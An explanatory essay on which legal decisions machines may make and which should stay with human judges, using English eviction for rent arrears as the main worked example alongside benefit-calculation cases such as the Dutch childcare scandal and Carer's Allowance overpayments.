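# Which legal decisions should stay with human judges: calculation, eviction and debt enforcement

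## What is being decided, and why eviction is the hard case

Governments and courts now have to settle which legal decisions a machine may take alone and which should stay with a human judge. Courts have used software for decades to keep accounts and work out interest. Artificial intelligence (AI) can also weigh a dispute and write reasons for a result, so courts could now hand over the decision itself. Sir Geoffrey Vos (2025), then Master of the Rolls, the judge who heads civil justice in England and Wales, addressed the question in *Innovations in the Housing Sector*, a speech to a conference of housing lawyers on 4 December 2025. He was sure that many property disputes "could be amenable to machine-made decision-making". He left for future discussion whether society would want a machine to decide if people may stay in their homes, though he thought that discussion "rather more urgent than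 many people imagine".

The issue was urgent because Parliament had just passed an Act ending evictions without stated grounds from May 2026, and Vos expected more contested possession cases as a result. In a possession case, a landlord or mortgage lender asks the court for a possession order, which entitles it to recover the property. The court service was also building an online platform for these claims, and Vos wanted its designers to assume that AI would help people prepare their cases and might later help resolve them. He said AI was already well suited to sorting out complicated payment records and could help a tenant without a lawyer turn disorganised complaints into any legal defence they supported.

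Much of a rent case consists of working out from payment records what the tenant owed, what they paid, and how much is outstanding. A machine can do this faster than a judge, and probably with fewer mistakes. But the resulting order can put a household out of its home. Few court decisions combine so much bookkeeping with such a serious consequence, which makes eviction the hard case in settling what machines may decide.

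### A question for the public

Five months after Vos's speech, the UK Supreme Court justice Lord Briggs (2026) guessed in *AI and Civil Justice* that the average taxpayer may be happy for a robot to decide a small dispute, such as one about a second-hand kettle sold on eBay. He thought the same taxpayer would, for now, prefer a human when someone could lose their liberty, their home or access to their children, or be ruined financially. He described the boundary as a threshold or spectrum that is hard to define, and he expected the public's view of it to shift over time.

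Briggs calls this a "democratic question", and he arrived at it by considering the courts' budget. Free AI tools now let people without lawyers draft a passable claim in minutes, so he expects a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized cases. Court staff and judges need far longer than that to read a claim, let alone rule on it. Ten years ago the civil courts made an annual surplus of about £100 million, which might have paid for more judges, but the pandemic wiped it out and it has not come back. Briggs doubts that taxpayers will want to fund a big increase in civil judges while the criminal courts have a worse backlog, and he rules out raising court fees to deter claimants. AI that summarises files and checks grammar would speed judges up, but not nearly enough to handle the extra cases.

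The remaining option is to let machines decide some of the cases. Briggs thinks the public should make that choice, not judges, because the public uses the courts and pays for them. It should say whom or what it wants to decide its disputes, and how much it will pay for a human to do it. In the meantime, he thinks judges should work out which human qualities matter in judging and make the case for them.

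A democratic majority could be content with an arrangement that works badly for people facing eviction. Most of the taxpayers who would save money from machine decisions will never face a possession hearing, and those who do are a small group with little political weight. The list of reserved matters is also a guess, as Briggs himself said. It rests on discussions he had during a review of the civil courts ten years earlier, long before anyone could put a legal problem to a chatbot.

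In the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, given in Sydney in August 2026, Vos (2026) also left the question to the legislature, but for a different reason. He argued that the right to a human judicial decision is so deeply entrenched that only legislation could change it. On his account, people already hold the right, and the democratic question is whether to take some of it away.

### Machine or person, official or court

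An automated decision is a decision with legal effect that a machine makes without any person deciding the case. In a machine-assisted decision, a person decides after a machine has calculated, summarised, drafted or recommended something. eBay's dispute resolution service resembles the automated kind, although eBay is a private company, not a court. Vos told his Sydney audience that the service handles 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90% of them without human intervention. As an example of an assisted decision, Briggs cited a tax tribunal judge who stated in a 2025 ruling that he had used AI to help produce it.

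Official policy in England and Wales commits judges to adopting AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI and Vos's successor as Master of the Rolls, issued this policy on 9 October 2026 in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that a judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. The trials so far have covered tasks such as transcription, redaction and building chronologies.

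The boundary between machine-assisted and automated decisions is hard to police, and Vos finds it the most difficult problem in the whole area. A machine that can do legal research for a judge can also answer the question that decides the case, much faster than the judge can check the answer. Vos warned that if a judge is given 1,000 such recommendations, pressure of time and money will lead to approval. Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Judicial Simulation*, describe an emerging practice they call "simulated judgments", in which a language model contributes to the written opinion while the judge keeps ultimate control of the decision and responsibility for it. Briggs doubts whether that would be enough if the machine did most of the work. If the judge only approved the AI's plan and then reviewed its draft, the litigant might not be getting what the public expects, a human judge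 deciding the case, and a decision described as machine-assisted might in substance be automated.

It also matters whether the machine takes over an official's decision or a judge's. Officials decide pensions, benefits and permits in enormous numbers, and someone who disagrees can usually challenge the result, ultimately before a court or tribunal. A judge can therefore still correct a machine's error, unless the error is in the final court decision, which cannot be appealed. Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, rested much of his argument on this difference. He said a government may use AI to set the amount of your pension, but a final judicial decision is your last chance to assert your rights.

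The word "final" needs some care because most court decisions can be appealed in some form. Vos thinks people may come to accept machine rulings on small disputes at first instance, meaning in the first court to hear the case, and he left open whether the law should then always guarantee an appeal to a human judge. Eviction by a private landlord fits this scheme poorly because the landlord, a party to the dispute, decides to bring the claim, and the court is the first neutral body to examine it. If a machine made the order, a household could lose its home before any impartial person had considered whether it should.

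### Thresholds and discretion

Some legal rules leave the decision-maker no choice. Under a fixed threshold, for example, the landlord gets a possession order once the tenant owes a set number of months' rent. Other rules give discretion, which is legal permission to choose between outcomes based on the facts of the case. A court with discretion might ask why the tenant fell behind and whether they are likely to catch up, and then refuse or postpone the order. English possession law contains both types of rule.

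A threshold also involves a judgment, but Parliament or a minister made it in advance and for everyone. They decided that a certain level of arrears was enough to justify eviction, whatever the reasons for the debt. This makes outcomes more predictable for landlords and tenants, and two tenants with the same debt get the same result. However, the rule takes no account of anything the drafters left out.

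A decision can be difficult without involving discretion. Suppose a tenant says she paid in cash and her landlord denies it. Finding out who is right may be very hard, and a judge may have to hear both of them and decide whom to believe, but the law gives nobody a choice about whether she paid. The judges' policy also treats assessing evidence and exercising discretion as separate tasks. *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (Scottish Legal News, 2026) reports that the policy bars AI from determining the outcome of a case and from displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. A case governed by a fixed threshold can therefore need a good deal of human work to establish the facts before the threshold is applied.

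### What machines can already do

For most of the history of computing, the line between thresholds and discretion also marked the limit of what computers could do. A program could compare a debt with a limit, but it could not read a letter about a lost job and a sick child and explain, in terms a lawyer would recognise, why the tenant should have another three months. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do both.

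Some institutions have built services on that ability. The American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution, has an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued on documents alone. AAA-ICDR (2025) announced that the system evaluates the merits of the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator then reviews. The system had yet to issue its first award by March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), so at that point there was no record to judge it by.

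The evidence on quality is more developed. Briggs thought in May 2026 that humans were, for the moment, better at reasoning, but results on a question with a settled legal answer point the other way. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a problem that 61 US federal judges had already tackled. The model followed the law every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Models can also explain the law well. In a blind test reported in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, 16 US law professors made nearly 3,000 comparisons of answers written for contract-law students and preferred the AI's answer to a fellow professor's 75% of the time.

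Neither experiment required a machine to weigh hardship. One had a correct answer built into its design, and the other concerned teaching. But they do show that software can produce a competent, reasoned ruling, and Briggs forecast that an AI platform could soon take a case all the way to a decision and a first draft of the judgment. Anyone who wants to keep a decision with a human judge therefore needs a reason why machines should not make it, and that reason must still hold as machines improve.

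### Two tests

Vos would let a machine decide wherever the parties give free and fully informed consent. Two builders who want a cheap ruling on an invoice could get one from a machine. Consent is less help with eviction, because the landlord may want a decision in minutes and the tenant may want a judge. Someone still has to settle which decisions a machine may make when one side objects.

One candidate test is whether the task requires discretion. Under this test, a human should decide when the law requires a choice between outcomes on the facts, and a machine may apply the law when it already fixes the outcome. The judges' policy partly supports this approach because it expressly protects the exercise of discretion. Vos relies on a similar idea when he suggests that machine decisions may begin with "largely algorithmic determinations", such as the assessment of damages for personal injury.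 The test is attractive because a lawyer can often apply it by reading the statute.

The other candidate test is how gravely the decision affects the person subject to it. Briggs's list of liberty, home, children and financial ruin is a version of this test. These have little in common as legal subjects, and some of the disputes that threaten them are legally simple, but they are on the list because of how much a person stands to lose. This test is harder to apply, because gravity comes in degrees and somebody has to decide the point at which a human must step in. Gravity also depends on the household, since a £300 debt that only irritates one can start another's financial collapse.

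The two tests can give different results, in either direction. Deciding whether a second-hand kettle was in "reasonable" condition takes some judgment, but only a few pounds are at stake, while a family can lose its home under a rule that leaves no room for judgment. A legislature can also change the result of the discretion test by replacing the word "reasonable" with a number. Under that test, removing the discretion removes the case for a human judge, even though the family stands to lose just as much as before.

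## Separating the arithmetic from the judgment in an eviction for rent arrears

English law applies both a numerical threshold and a test of reasonableness to rent arrears, often in the same claim. Suppose two tenants in England, Maya and Tom, each pay a private landlord £1,000 a month. Maya owes £3,000 and Tom owes £2,990. If the landlords prove those debts, a judge must order Maya to leave, whatever her reasons for falling behind, but may let Tom stay while he pays off the debt.

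Maya's landlord can use Ground 8 of the *Housing Act 1988*. This ground for eviction is mandatory, which means the court must order possession once the landlord proves it. The Renters' Rights Act 2025 made Ground 8 harder to use from 1 May 2026. The arrears threshold rose from two months' rent to three for tenants who pay monthly, and from eight weeks' rent to 13 for those who pay weekly, according to the housing charity Shelter's *What the Renters' Rights Act means for possession claims*. The notice period doubled to four weeks. The government wanted to give tenants in temporary difficulty more time to repay without leaving landlords with unsustainable costs, according to Property Industry Eye's *Government publishes guide to Renters' Rights Act*.

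Tom's landlord has to rely on Ground 10, which covers any unpaid rent, or Ground 11, which covers persistently late payment even if the tenant has since caught up. Both are discretionary, so the court orders possession only if it finds that reasonable. Shelter's *What the Renters' Rights Act means for rent arrears evictions* says the 2025 Act changed only Ground 8, the one tenants find hardest to defend. Landlords usually list all three grounds and can decide at the hearing which to pursue, according to Shelter's *Assured tenancy mandatory grounds from 1 May 2026*.

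### What the tenant owes

In a simple case, working out the rent due is arithmetic: twelve months at £1,000 comes to £12,000. But Ground 8 counts only rent "lawfully due", and establishing that can take legal work. Vos told the housing lawyers that a tenant can now freeze a proposed rent increase by applying to a tribunal. The increase takes effect only when the tribunal decides, and the landlord cannot backdate it. Suppose Maya's landlord tried to raise her rent from £1,000 to £1,100 and she went to the tribunal. If her rent account charged the new rent for the four months she waited, it would overstate her debt by £400.

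Adding up the payments is also arithmetic, unless the landlord and tenant disagree about what was paid and a judge has to settle the facts first. Ground 8 counts only unpaid rent, so if Maya's £3,000 includes a £40 locksmith's bill, she owes £2,960 in rent and the ground fails. Software could subtract the £40, but only if someone had recorded it as something other than rent.

Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can include money for rent. Since May 2026 a court applying Ground 8 has had to ignore arrears caused solely by a delay in paying that benefit, as the law firm Lightfoots' *The Renters Rights Act 2025* (2025) explains. If £900 of Maya's £3,000 arrears is due only to late Universal Credit, the court counts £2,100. The subtraction is easy, but it is hard to find out why the money is missing, which a landlord usually cannot tell from a rent account. The exclusion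 also looks narrow, because it does not seem to help a tenant whose benefit the government has cut rather than delayed.

A tenant can also bring a counterclaim, and then the arithmetic may depend on a judgment. Suppose Maya's flat has been damp for six months because her landlord ignored a leak. She can claim compensation and set it against the rent she owes. If the judge awards her £600, her debt falls to £2,400 and the landlord loses the mandatory ground. Maya is entitled to whatever the damp was worth, so strictly speaking the judge has no discretion over the award. But no statute sets a price for damp, and two careful judges could easily value the same damp at £400 and £800.

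Disputes like these can take longer than a first possession hearing allows. The court rules therefore require a judge to give directions for preparing the case if the tenant disputes the claim on grounds that appear substantial. *Must a defended possession claim at first hearing be adjourned with directions?*, by the law firm Anthony Collins, describes a case in which the judge instead made a possession order against a property guardian (someone who lives in an otherwise empty building to keep it secure) who had raised three defences. An appeal judge overturned the order and sent the case back.

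### Whether the notice was valid

Before going to court, a landlord has to serve a notice that lists the grounds, explains how they apply and gives the date after which proceedings can start. Counting the four-week notice period is arithmetic. Whether the notice reached the tenant is a question of fact, and whether it explained the grounds well enough is a question of legal interpretation.

The law sometimes avoids a factual question by assuming the answer. Once the landlord goes to court, the tenant must receive the claim papers at least 21 days before the hearing. According to Shelter's *Possession proceedings process*, the law treats posted papers as served on the second day after posting, regardless of when they arrive. A computer can apply that rule perfectly because it does not depend on what happened to the letter, but the tenant bears the risk that the letter goes astray.

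Rigid rules can hurt landlords too. On Grounds 10 and 11, a court can excuse a landlord from serving a valid notice if it thinks doing so is just and equitable. Shelter notes that courts have no such power on Ground 8. So if Maya's landlord relied on Ground 8 and gave her three weeks' notice instead of four, the judge could not overlook the mistake.

### Whether the debt reaches the threshold

Once the court knows the debt and the rent, Ground 8 requires only a comparison. The court makes it twice, because the tenant must owe at least three months' rent both on the day the landlord serves notice and on the day of the hearing. These are the results at a rent of £1,000 a month, assuming the notice is valid and the tenant has no other defence:

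| Owed at notice | Owed at hearing | Ground 8 | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3,000 | £3,000 | Met | The judge must order possession |
| £2,990 | £2,990 | Not met | The judge decides whether eviction is reasonable |
| £3,000 | £2,950, after the tenant pays an extra £50 | Not met | The judge decides whether eviction is reasonable |
| £2,990 | £3,990, after another missed month | Not met, because the debt was too small at notice | The judge decides, or the landlord serves a new notice and starts again |
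| £3,000, including £900 of late Universal Credit | The same | Not met, because only £2,100 counts | The judge decides whether eviction is reasonable |

A payment of £50 can therefore save Maya from a mandatory eviction by letting the judge decide whether to evict her, though it does not clear her debt or guarantee that she can stay. The same payment does much less for Tom, because his judge can already make that decision, but it might help show that he is trying to pay.

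In practice, Maya would need to find far more than £50. Suppose her landlord serves notice on 2 June, when she owes £3,000, and the hearing takes place on 20 August. Rent falls due again on 1 July and 1 August, so she must pay £2,000 just to keep the debt at £3,000. Paying £2,050 would take her below the Ground 8 threshold, but if she paid nothing she would owe £5,000 by the hearing, and £50 would make no difference. The small payment helps only a tenant who has kept up with her current rent, which also suggests that she could afford to stay.

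Timing matters as much as the amount. Maya can defeat the mandatory ground if she has £50 on the day of the hearing, but not if her wages arrive the next morning. In *North British Housing Association v Matthews* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that a judge may not adjourn a Ground 8 case to let the tenant pay unless the circumstances are exceptional, such as when a tenant is robbed on the way to court with the arrears in cash. The court did not regard late housing benefit as exceptional, so the new exclusion for late Universal Credit gives tenants some of the protection that the judges had felt unable to give.

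### Whether eviction is reasonable, and on what terms

In Tom's case, the court has to decide whether the landlord has proved the ground and whether it is reasonable to make a possession order. Shelter's *Assured discretionary grounds for private tenancies before 1 May 2026* sets out the same test for older notices and social tenancies. The court may need only Tom's rent account to decide the first question. The second is a matter of discretion, and a judge can consider why he fell behind, whether he has done so before, what he can now afford, who lives with him and how badly the landlord needs the money. The law does not set how much weight to give factors such as a sick child or a landlord's unpaid mortgage.

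If the judge decides that an order is reasonable, the judge must also choose its terms. One option is a suspended order, which the landlord cannot enforce while Tom keeps to its conditions. These normally require him to pay his rent plus something towards the arrears, and he can make an offer on the court's defence form. A calculator can show that he would clear £2,990 in 60 months by paying an extra £50 a month, or in 30 months by paying £100. The judge still has to establish as a fact whether Tom can spare £100, and use discretion to decide whether the landlord should have to wait five years.

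If Tom misses a payment, his landlord can ask for a warrant authorising bailiffs to evict him, and Tom can ask the court to suspend it. The Ministry of Justice rules for Possession Claims Online, the older system, have let landlords and tenants make these requests electronically for years. Until the bailiffs carry out the eviction, the judge can still decide whether to suspend the warrant, so Tom may get several chances to explain what went wrong.

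Maya gets none of this because her case rests on a mandatory ground. The court usually sets the possession date 14 days after the hearing, and it can allow up to 42 days in cases of exceptional hardship. After a hearing on 20 August, she would normally have to leave by 3 September, and by 1 October at the latest. Bailiffs may take longer to arrive, but the judge cannot set a later date. Deciding whether her hardship is exceptional requires judgment, but it can give her at most four more weeks. Even if she has a job starting on Monday and promises £500 from her first wages, the judge must make the order.

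### What a human judge can do for Maya

Suppose Parliament reserved every possession order for a human judge. If the landlord's figures were right and Maya had no other defence, she would still lose her home, just as she would if a machine made the order. Having a human judge protects her very little unless the law also lets the judge choose whether to make the order.

She might still benefit from a judge who checks the figures, notices the locksmith's bill, asks whether she has applied for Universal Credit, or realises that her complaints about damp amount to a counterclaim. Any of these could bring the debt below £3,000 and let the judge consider whether eviction is reasonable. But this argument rests on careful fact-finding, so it would weaken if machines became better than a hurried judge at asking those questions.

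Maya's landlord does have a choice. A landlord who has proved Ground 8 can agree to a repayment plan instead, or proceed only on the discretionary grounds. Many landlords would rather have a paying tenant than an empty flat. But under a fixed threshold, the decision to show mercy rests with the person who is owed the money, and a landlord who wants the flat back for other reasons can refuse.

Landlords with mortgages to pay have good reason to want the predictability of a threshold. But wherever Parliament sets it, some tenants will exceed it by only £10. Parliament could reduce the harm by letting courts refuse possession in unusual cases, but landlords would then lose some of the certainty that Ground 8 gives them.

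Ground 8 is therefore an awkward case for both tests. The discretion test would let a machine make the order and the gravity test would keep it for a human, but neither result helps Maya much if the amount is correct. Tom has more to lose from automation, because a machine would take over a choice that might keep him housed.

### Proportionality

Human rights law has given some tenants a way around mandatory rules. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects a person's home. A public authority may interfere with the home only for a legitimate aim and by proportionate means, so a court has to ask whether the aim justifies the harm to this particular person. A fixed threshold is designed to avoid that kind of individual judgment.

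The European Court of Human Rights applied this idea to eviction in *McCann v United Kingdom* (2008). Mr McCann and his wife were joint tenants of a council house, and she moved out when the marriage broke down. At the council's request, she later signed a notice ending the tenancy, without understanding that it would also end her husband's right to live there. He then had almost no defence under English law. The Court found a breach of Article 8 because anyone at risk of losing their home should in principle be able to have an independent tribunal consider whether the eviction is proportionate, even if their right to live there has already ended under national law.

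The UK Supreme Court adopted the principle in *Manchester City Council v Pinnock* (2010). Mr Pinnock had lived in his council house for more than 30 years, but the council had reduced his legal protection because of his family's antisocial behaviour. The statute appeared to oblige a court to order possession as long as the council had followed the right procedure. The Supreme Court interpreted it as also letting the court consider whether eviction was proportionate. Mr Pinnock still lost because the judges thought his eviction was proportionate, and they expected most tenants who used this defence to lose.

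Maya cannot use it, because her landlord is private. The Supreme Court settled the point in *McDonald v McDonald* (2016). Fiona McDonald, who had serious mental health problems, lived in a house her parents had bought for her with a loan. They fell behind with the loan, and receivers appointed by the lender sought possession in the parents' names. The trial judge said he would have found eviction disproportionate if the law had allowed him to consider the question. The Supreme Court held that it did not, because Parliament had already balanced the interests of private landlords and tenants in housing legislation, and a court could not use Article 8 to strike a different balance between two private parties. The European Court later rejected her complaint.

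The landlords in McDonald used the no-grounds procedure that the 2025 Act has since abolished, so the case was not about arrears, but its reasoning fits Ground 8 at least as well. Parliament considered how much debt should make eviction certain and, in 2025, chose three months' rent. A private tenant who asks a court to weigh the harm again is asking it to reopen that decision.

Two tenants with the same debt can have different rights depending on who their landlord is. A tenant of a council, or of a housing association that the law treats as a public authority, can raise proportionality, although usually without success. A private tenant generally needs a different defence, mainly the Equality Act, which Shelter lists among the possible defences to a mandatory ground. If Maya's arrears arose from a disability that her landlord knew about, the landlord might have to show that evicting her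 was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Even a Ground 8 case can therefore require a judge to weigh one person's need against another's, and a machine that checked only the arrears would miss this defence.

Parliament could still add a proportionality test to Ground 8, because the Supreme Court in *McDonald* decided only what judges could do under the existing legislation.

### What the new online service automates

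The courts are computerising possession claims while demand rises. Landlords brought 23,635 claims from April to June 2026, 6% more than in the same months of 2025 (Sidki, 2026, in *Property Journal*). By November the reported increase since the Act took effect had reached 21%, with a 68% jump in accelerated claims, which a judge can decide on paper without a hearing (Ministry of Justice statistics, reported in Loc, 2026, *Eviction cases rise 21% following Renters' Rights Act*). Much of the jump was probably a last rush of no-grounds evictions, because landlords who had served notice before May had until the end of July at the latest to start a claim, so it does not show that arrears cases rose by nearly as much.

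The new online service for possession claims has started on a very small scale. In December 2025 Vos expected its first version in late spring. The rules behind it, the *Online Procedure Rules 2026* (Online Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), came into force on 7 September 2026, and the service opened on 29 September for properties covered by the county courts in Bradford, Huddersfield and Wandsworth. A fourth pilot, in Caernarfon in Wales, was due to begin on 15 October. *First pilots under Online Procedure Rules go live* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that only social landlords can use the service at first. They enter information and upload documents over about 30 screens, which include a question about whether they have tried to settle. Solicitors still have to use the older online system or a claim form, and people without lawyers can use paper.

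The committee that writes the rules had published a draft of the detailed procedure on 26 August, and a practice direction setting out the procedure accompanied the launch. Under the draft, the system automatically sets the date of the first hearing. The hearing must take place within eight weeks of the start of the claim, but at least 28 days after the start and at least 21 days after the tenant is treated as having received the papers. Propertymark's summary for letting agents, *Digital possession service set for phased launch in September 2026* (2026), gives these limits. The first phase leaves out accelerated claims, appeals and warrants for eviction. The service therefore automates document filing and hearing scheduling, while judges still decide whether to order possession.

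Excello Law's *Possession Claims Are Going Digital* (2026) reports that the draft requires landlords to update and verify the arrears within a day of each hearing, or the figure given at the start of the claim stands. This could affect a tenant in Maya's position once the service reaches private landlords. Suppose she owed £3,000 when the claim began and has since paid her current rent and an extra £50. If her landlord does not update the account, the file will still show £3,000. The Housing Act test uses the debt on the day of the hearing, so the judge needs to ask about later payments. Software that compared the old figure with the threshold would get the case wrong even though its arithmetic was correct.

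The rule committee has been careful about where authority lies. The Online Procedure Rule Committee's *OPRC April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record its decision to describe disputes as "resolved using digital means", not "by" them, to avoid suggesting that technology resolves disputes in place of judges. Its *Minutes of meeting on 17 June 2026* (2026) record members' agreement that the design of a screen cannot make rules and that substantive changes in procedure need the committee's approval. Members also want anyone to be able to find out how the live system works without having to bring or defend a claim. They supported developing a plan for AI's future role and noted that they might need expert help.

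An automatic arrears check would be technically easy to add, because the service already collects the rent statement and the notice. But the check would need to apply the right law to each landlord. Housing associations in England remain under the old version of Ground 8 until October 2027, so a housing association tenant in Bradford who pays £1,000 a month reaches the mandatory threshold at £2,000. With Tom's debt of £2,990, that tenant would face mandatory eviction if the landlord chose to use Ground 8.

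## Checking what the rule leaves out: correct sums with harsh results

A possession service could hold perfect payment records, apply the right version of Ground 8 to every tenant, and still produce evictions that most people would find too harsh. Courts have little experience of automating such decisions, but benefits departments have calculated entitlements and debts by computer for millions of people, and some of their worst results came from calculations that were arithmetically correct.

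When a calculated decision does serious damage, there are three possible faults. The sum may be wrong because it rests on false facts or on a method the law does not allow. The sum may be right, but the rule may be too harsh and allow no exceptions. Or the sum may be right, but the decision-maker may not have used a legal power to be lenient. A reviewer can tell these apart by recalculating the result from the true facts, then searching the legislation for words such as "may", "reasonable" or "exceptional" that would have permitted a different outcome.

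Better data will correct a wrong sum but will not fix a harsh rule. Sending the case to a human does not fix the rule either, as Maya's case showed, and a power to be lenient helps only if someone is willing to use it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts incorrectly. From 2015, the government divided people's annual income evenly across fortnights, treated the result as their actual fortnightly earnings, and demanded benefits back on that basis. Many people owed less than the government claimed, or nothing, and in 2019 it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

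### Dutch childcare benefit: all or nothing

Parents in the Netherlands who use registered childcare can claim a benefit towards the cost. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance, and parents pay the rest of the cost. For years the authority held that a parent who could not prove she had paid the full cost had no right to any benefit for that year. A missing receipt or a small unpaid contribution could therefore lead the authority to demand back the whole year's benefit.

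Suppose a year's childcare cost €12,000, of which the benefit covered €10,800 and the parent owed €1,200. If she paid only €900 of her share, she was €300 short and had to repay the whole €10,800. Under a proportionate calculation, she would keep 97.5% of the benefit, because the provider had received 97.5% of its fees, and would repay €270.

Parents challenged these demands in court, but for years the courts read the law strictly. The highest general administrative court, part of the Council of State, held that the legislation left no room to reduce the benefit in proportion or to consider what repayment would do to a family. Lower courts generally followed. Human judges decided all of these cases, and the families still had to repay the money.

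On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and ruled that the authority could calculate the benefit in proportion to what a parent had paid, and that it had to weigh the consequences before recovering the full amount. Parliament had not changed the law in the meantime, so the rule that judges had treated as harsh had already allowed leniency. A reviewer who finds no room for leniency should therefore check whether the statute itself rules it out or only the courts' usual reading of it does.

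The ruling relied on a general duty of proportionality in Dutch administrative law. In 2020 parliament passed legislation to help people affected by past recoveries. Benefits law now also contains a hardship clause, which lets officials depart from a rule when its result would be too harsh. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 and blamed judges as well as ministers, officials and parliament. The government resigned the following month. The Council of State later accepted that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

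The same scandal also involved discrimination, a separate fault. The tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications to check, and not having Dutch nationality could raise a parent's score. Removing the bias would have changed which parents faced the all-or-nothing rule, but the rule would have been just as harsh.

### Carer's Allowance: £1 too much

Britain has a similar rule in Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after a disabled person for at least 35 hours a week. It has been worth £86.45 a week in England and Wales since April 2026. Carers may also do paid work if they earn no more than £204 a week after tax, National Insurance and certain expenses. If they earn a penny more, they lose the whole payment for that week.

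Suppose Ruth receives Carer's Allowance for looking after her father and takes home £205 a week from a part-time job. That is £1 a week over the earnings limit, or £52 over a year. She had no right to the allowance in any of the 52 weeks, so if the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) notices only at the end of the year, it can demand 52 × £86.45, or £4,495.40. It may add a £50 penalty if it thinks she was negligent in not reporting her earnings.

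The data behind these debts seem to be sound. The government asked Liz Sayce to investigate why so many carers owed money. Her *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025) found no evidence that the tax authority's earnings figures were wrong, so she rejected the comparison some people had made with the Post Office's Horizon system, whose faulty accounts led to wrongful prosecutions. One carer in the review worked 15 hours a week at the minimum wage, and a rise in that wage put her 15p a week over the earnings limit. By the time DWP noticed, she owed more than £2,000 because she had earned a total of less than £5 too much.

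The limit is meant as a rough check that the carer still has time to provide 35 hours of care. Ruth's job takes about 16 hours a week at the minimum wage, so work and care together come to 51 hours. Her extra £1 has almost no bearing on how much care her father gets, and the rule doesn't check that care directly.

Delay makes the debts larger. The tax authority alerts DWP when a carer's pay appears to exceed the limit, but for several years DWP investigated only about half of the alerts, because that was enough to meet its savings target. One alert stayed in the system for more than five years. DWP has since received funding to check every alert. In February 2025 about 86,900 people had outstanding debts for earning too much. Most debts are smaller than Ruth's. The average new Carer's Allowance overpayment, from any cause, was £988 in 2023–24, although 339 new overpayments exceeded £10,000.

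Ruth's debt might also shrink or disappear if DWP looked at all her benefits together. About 70% of people who receive Carer's Allowance also claim Universal Credit or another means-tested benefit, and Universal Credit falls by £1 for every £1 of Carer's Allowance. If Ruth claimed both, losing Carer's Allowance should have entitled her to more Universal Credit. But the two systems are not linked, so she would have to ask for the arrears herself, and Sayce found that some carers had repaid debts that these arrears should have cancelled. Each benefit's calculation can be correct while the household repays money it should have been allowed to keep.

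### The power to average, and the power to forgive

Some carers' debts have a different cause. The regulations let DWP average a carer's earnings if they fluctuate, for example over one complete cycle of work. Suppose another carer, Ben, takes home £250 one week and £150 the next, all year round. This is how he compares with Ruth:

| Carer | Weekly take-home pay | Average | Year's debt if DWP judges each week separately | Year's debt after averaging |
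|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | £205 every week | £205 | £4,495.40 | £4,495.40 |
| Ben | £250 and £150 in turn | £200 | £2,247.70 | None |

No method of averaging would bring Ruth's earnings below the limit, so her problem is the rule itself. Ben's problem is that nobody used the power to average his earnings. DWP's 2020 guidance to staff set such narrow conditions for averaging that several staff told Sayce they had never had a case that qualified. Meanwhile, the government told carers on its website that their earnings might be averaged, and many assumed this meant over a year.

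The UK government largely accepted her criticism. Its *Government Response to the Independent Review of Carer’s Allowance Overpayments* (2025) agreed that the guidance had misstated the law on fluctuating earnings from 2015 until summer 2025. Ben's debt therefore looks like a wrong sum as well, since DWP worked it out without considering a method the law provided. DWP has rewritten the guidance, and a minister gave Parliament more detail of the plan to reassess old cases in a statement on 13 April 2026 (UK Parliament, 2026). The reassessment covers overpayments between 10 April 2015 and 2 September 2025, according to the government's *Review of Carer’s Allowance Overpayments*, and some carers may get refunds.

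A carer in Ruth's position would gain nothing from it, because her earnings do not fluctuate. She needs a taper, which would reduce the benefit gradually as her earnings rose. The government is exploring one but expects it to be several years away, because DWP would have to rebuild its computer systems first.

Ruth could ask DWP to waive the debt. DWP can do this in very exceptional circumstances, if there is reasonable evidence that repayment would harm the health or welfare of the debtor or their family. In 2025–26 it received 18 such requests about Carer's Allowance and approved three, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026). The tiny number of requests from such a large group of debtors matters more than the refusal rate. Sayce found that some carers were afraid to contact DWP or did not know what help was available, and a waiver that debtors have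 to request does little for them.

### Two wages in one month

Universal Credit is much more automated. Employers report wages to the tax authority, which passes the figures to DWP, and a computer works out each award. It counts the wages that arrive within an assessment period, which lasts a month and starts on the same day of the month as the original claim.

Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady with a young daughter, earned £472 a month. Her employer paid her on the last working day. She happened to claim Universal Credit on 31 August 2017, so each of her assessment periods began on the last day of a month. When that day was a weekend or bank holiday, her wages came early and fell in the same period as the previous month's. The computer then counted two months' wages in one period and none in the next.

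The two months did not balance out, because she could use her work allowance only once. Under Universal Credit, she could earn £192 a month before her benefit was reduced by 63% of the rest of her wages. With one wage in each of two periods, she would have lost £176.40 of benefit each time, or £352.80 in total. With both wages in the first period, she lost £473.76. The difference was about £121, and on her pay dates it arose four times in 2018, which fits her estimate that she lost around £500 a year.

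Johnson and three other single mothers went to court. One of them, Claire Woods, had a sister who also claimed Universal Credit but avoided the problem because her assessment periods began on the 15th. Another, Erin Barrett, fell about £1,800 behind with her rent.

The High Court tried to solve the problem by reading the regulations to allow adjustments, because they said that earnings should be "based on" the amounts received in the period. In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because Parliament had approved a scheme for a computer to run without an official evaluating each case. Automation therefore affected the Court of Appeal's reading of the regulations, and under that reading the calculation was correct.

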